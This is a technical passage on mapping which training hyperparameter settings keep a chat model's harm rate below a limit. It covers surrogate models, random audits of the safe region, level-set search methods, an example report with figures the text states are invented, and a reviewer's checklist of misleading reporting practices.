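For a small problem, the team should first check whether it needs a surrogate. At 45 minutes per run, the 60 runs above take 45 hours on two graphics processors. Running each of the 120 settings in the full grid once would take 90 hours, which may be worth the extra time. A third hyperparameter with five values would raise the full grid to 600 runs, and then only a surrogate is practical.

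*ROBOGATE* (2026) maps where a robot's control policy fails in simulation, using two stages on a larger scale. The first stage spreads runs evenly over the parameter space. The software then divides each parameter's range into ten bins and marks the bins with a success rate between 30% and 70% as the boundary. The second stage runs another 10,000 simulations where the marked ranges of all parameters overlap.

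This way of locating the boundary can miss danger that depends on a combination of values. Suppose a robot fails whenever two parameters are both in the top fifth of their ranges, and succeeds otherwise. Every bin then has a success rate of either 100% or 80%, so the software marks no boundary. Harm from a high learning rate combined with a small batch could go undetected in the same way. A surrogate that models both values together doesn't have this problem.

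### Mapping when a trial hurts someone

Showing that a setting is unsafe usually requires measuring harm at or near it. On live traffic, that means harming users to complete a map, which the team has no reason to do. A map built only from safe live trials therefore has a safe region, a large undetermined region and hardly any settings labelled unsafe. A careless reader could conclude from the scarcity of unsafe labels that the danger is small.

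The unsafe part of a map of hyperparameter settings has to come from simulation or stored data. A company that tunes a content filter's threshold can apply other thresholds to stored messages and count the messages each would have let through, without showing them to anyone. This works well for existing messages, but it can't show how attackers would change their behaviour if the filter became weaker.

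Stenger and colleagues describe how the surrogate can include a fast simulator's predictions directly, and how the search can treat a slow one as a separate source of measurements that takes fewer resources than real trials. *Robust Transfer Learning for Active Level Set Estimation* (2024) starts the map from a simulator's predictions and corrects them locally wherever real measurements differ. If the simulator predicts 3% harm and a real trial finds 4.5%, the correction raises predictions nearby and leaves distant ones unchanged. In a live search, the real measurements all come from the safe side, so predictions far beyond the boundary stay uncorrected. The team should label that area "unsafe in simulation".

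Data from other systems can also show where else to look. Castell Blasco and Bouton start a safe search for one antenna with data from the most similar one. In one example, the surrogate then had three separate safe regions, including some that a search from a single starting point might have missed. The method depends on the two antennas behaving alike. Castell Blasco and Bouton judge similarity by comparing results for different beam widths, and assume that antennas similar in this respect also respond similarly to changes in tilt. This held in their simulations. A safe region borrowed this way is worth simulating, but it isn't enough evidence to try a setting on users of a real network.

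### A random audit of the safe region

A wrong kernel can make an unsafe region look safe. The team can check the region without relying on the surrogate by drawing settings from it at random, then training and testing a new model at each one. If 59 random settings produce no violations, the zero-failure formula, applied to settings instead of outputs, gives 95% confidence that less than 5% of the region is unsafe. If one of the 59 produces a violation, the upper bound on the unsafe share rises to 7.8%. To allow for one violation and still show that the share is below 5%, the team must plan for 93 settings from the start.

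The meaning of "5% of the region" depends on how the team draws the settings. Learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ make up 56% of the range from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ if the team draws evenly, but 30% if it draws evenly on a logarithmic scale. The logarithmic scale suits learning rates because people usually change them by multiplying or dividing. The team should also draw a new training seed each time, so that the result describes the risk of getting an unsafe model for someone who picks a setting at random from the region and trains once.

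The bound holds only if the team classifies every audited model correctly, which takes a lot of testing. The harm test must catch models over the limit, and it must also reliably pass safe ones, because 59 tests give many chances for a false alarm. Suppose every model in the region is safe, with a true harm rate of 2%. With 208 prompts and up to five harmful answers allowed, each model has a 76% chance of passing, so about 14 of the 59 would fail and the audit would be useless.

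With 700 prompts and up to 25 harmful answers allowed, a model with a harm rate of exactly 5% still passes less than 5% of the time, and the chance that all 59 safe models pass is about 87%. The audit then takes 59 training runs, or 44 hours on two processors, and 41,300 judged answers. Because the test can still miss one unsafe model in 20, the bound is 5/0.95 = 5.3%. If the harm test caught only 80% of unsafe models, the bound would be 6.3%, and getting it back to 5% would take 74 clean settings. These figures don't include the judge's errors, so the pass mark has to allow for them.

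Few teams have the resources to do that for one map. The 14 runs in the chat team's plan show only that less than 20% of the region mapped as safe is unsafe. This is a weak claim, but the runs would reveal a surrogate that is badly wrong.

If the audit finds a violation, the team should correct the map and run a new audit of the corrected region. The team should not cut out the area around the violation and report the other 58 settings as a clean audit of what remains, because it would have drawn the new boundary after seeing the results. It should still add the violation and all 58 safe results to the surrogate's data.

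### Unsafe regions that can still escape

An audit puts an upper bound on the total size of the unsafe area but doesn't show that there is none. If 1% of the region is unsafe, 59 random settings all miss it 55% of the time. A complete grid search misses any unsafe strip that lies between two neighbouring learning rates on the grid. If the strip covers 4% of the region, an audit of 59 random settings with learning rates drawn from a continuous range still misses it 9% of the time.

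Bryan and colleagues mapped which values of seven cosmological parameters fit measurements of the early universe's radiation. An earlier grid of 5.6 million points had none in one of the three regions that fit, while their own search placed 5,488 of its 603,384 points there. The straddle rule may not explain all of this improvement, because the search started from several hundred thousand random points, some of which may have landed in the region first. Either way, a regular grid can easily miss a region, so every map should include some random trials.

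Sudden jumps in harm are another danger. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) notes that mapping with Gaussian processes assumes that the function is at least continuous. Suppose batches above 128 don't fit in memory, so the training code splits them up, and a mistake in that code makes training much harsher. Harm would then jump between 128 and 256. A surrogate fitted to data in which harm falls smoothly up to 128 would predict even less harm at 256, with too little uncertainty. The team should list every value at which the software changes its behaviour and test on both sides of each one.

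Each additional hyperparameter makes small regions harder to find. With ten hyperparameters, an unsafe region that covers half the range of every one of them takes up only 0.1% of the space, and 59 random settings miss it 94% of the time. In *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions*, Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues (2026) tested mapping with up to 1,000 inputs. On both problems of that size, the straddle rule found almost none of the region above the threshold. With so many inputs, uncertainty was high everywhere, so the rule scored all settings about the same and its choices were close to random.

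Ngo and colleagues' method keeps several small search areas on the boundary and uses a second rule to start new ones elsewhere. It was at least as accurate as the other methods on most of eight problems, but at 1,000 inputs it took over seven hours of computing, compared with less than ten minutes for the straddle rule. They classify every setting as above or below the threshold by its predicted mean, so a harm map made this way would still need a class for undetermined settings.

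A setting can also be safe on average but unsafe in some training runs. The team may want to map the settings where at most 10% of runs, across random seeds, exceed the limit. *Bayesian Active Learning of (small) Quantile Sets through Expected Estimator Modification* (Ait Abdelmalek-Lomenech, Bect and Vazquez, 2025) addresses problems of this form, in which the team controls some inputs and chance determines the others. Its sampling method is designed to locate the target set when it is small.

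### A report filled in for the chat team

The team's map covers 20 learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 7.9 × 10⁻⁵, each about 1.26 times the one before, and six batch sizes. All figures here are invented. With β = 1.96 and a 5% limit, the map for harm in English is:

| Batch size | Safe learning rates | Undetermined | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | up to 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | from 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
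| 16 | up to 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | from 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 32 | up to 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | from 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 64 | up to 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | from 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 128 | up to 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | from 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 256 | none | all | none |

The engineer who wants to double the learning rate to 2 × 10⁻⁵ at a batch size of 64 can see that nobody knows whether it is safe. The rest of the report gives her what she needs to judge the map:

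| Entry | Chat team |
|---|---|
| Chosen setting | Learning rate 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, batch size 64; the team deploys only the saved model that passed confirmation |
| Ranges searched | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ to 7.9 × 10⁻⁵, batch size 8 to 256; fixed before trial 1 and not changed since |
| Held fixed | Base model, training data, one pass over the data, system prompt |
| Trials | 60: 30 for the search, 16 for the map, 14 for the audit |
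| Outcomes | 52 fully tested, 1 partly tested (provider blocked 12 answers), 3 diverged, 4 ran out of memory at batch size 256 |
| Harm not measured | Portuguese (no translated prompts); harm after 90 days of stored memory (due in January) |
| Shares of the 120 settings | Safe 49 (41%), undetermined 41 (34%), unsafe 30 (25%) |
| Basis of the labels | Direct harm tests at 22 safe, 9 undetermined and 15 unsafe settings; the surrogate predicts the rest |
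| Worst harm seen | 76 harmful answers out of 200 (38%), at learning rate 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, batch size 8 |
| Nearest unsafe setting, changing the learning rate only | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, about three times the chosen value |
| Nearest setting not known to be safe | Learning rate 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or batch size 32 |
| Random audit | 14 settings from the safe region, 700 prompts each, no violations: less than 20% of the region is unsafe, with 95% confidence |
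| Assumptions | Harm changes smoothly between settings (Matérn 5/2 kernel); the judge catches at least 80% of harmful answers at every setting |
| Results that would change the map | Any violation in the safe region; human labels that put the judge's catch rate below 80%; a January memory test above 5%; a new base model or dataset, which makes the whole map invalid |

The report gives two distances because the distance to the nearest unsafe setting can be misleading on its own. A reader who saw only that distance might think the learning rate could almost triple before anything went wrong, but the team labels a setting unsafe only when the evidence is strong. Harm may cross the limit anywhere in the undetermined band, which begins one step above the chosen setting. The team gives the distances as changes to one value at a time, because a single figure combining learning rate and batch size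 would depend on how the two were scaled. Someone who changes both values has to look at the map.

The 20 settings with a batch size of 256 also need an explanation. They are almost half of the 41 undetermined settings, and more harm tests won't resolve them because there is no model to test. The other 21 lie between the safe and unsafe regions, where further training runs would help.

### What a reviewer should look for

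A reviewer needs the trial record as well as the report, because most of the faults below are invisible in the finished map.

- **Blank areas drawn as safe.** A colour map of the predicted mean has a colour everywhere. If the surrogate's prior mean is 3% with a standard deviation of 3 points, untested areas appear safely below 5%, although their intervals reach 8.9%. The reviewer should ask for a map based on the intervals, with every trial marked on it.

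- **Ranges narrowed after bad results.** If the chat team dropped every learning rate above 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ from its map, 90 settings would remain, 49 of them safe and six unsafe. The safe share would rise from 41% to 54% and the unsafe share would fall from 25% to 7%, with no new measurement. The earliest version of the search configuration shows the original ranges.

- **Missing trials.** The trial numbers should have no gaps, and the outcomes should add up to the number of runs that the computing logs record.

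- **Undetermined settings counted as safe.** "No violations in 75% of the space" can mean 41% safe and 34% unknown, as it would here.

- **A limit or confidence level chosen late.** A setting with a predicted harm of 4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points is undetermined at β = 1.96, where its interval reaches 5.6%, but safe at β = 1, where it reaches 4.8%. Both L and β need a date earlier than the first trial.

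- **Harm types averaged together.** A setting with 2% harm in English and 12% in Portuguese averages 4% if 80% of the prompts are in English. Each type with its own limit needs its own map, and a setting is safe overall only if it is safe on all of them.

- **An audit that wasn't random.** The reviewer should ask for the random seed and the list of settings drawn from it, then check that the team tested all of them. If two or three are missing because training failed, they count against the region until somebody finds out why.

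- **A map that outlived its system.** The base model, data, prompts and judge in the report should match the current ones. A team that replaced its judge in March can't use a map from February without testing some of the old models again.

The reviewer can also pick a few settings labelled safe, preferably far from any trial, and ask the team to repeat the surrogate check with a rougher kernel to see whether those settings are still labelled safe.
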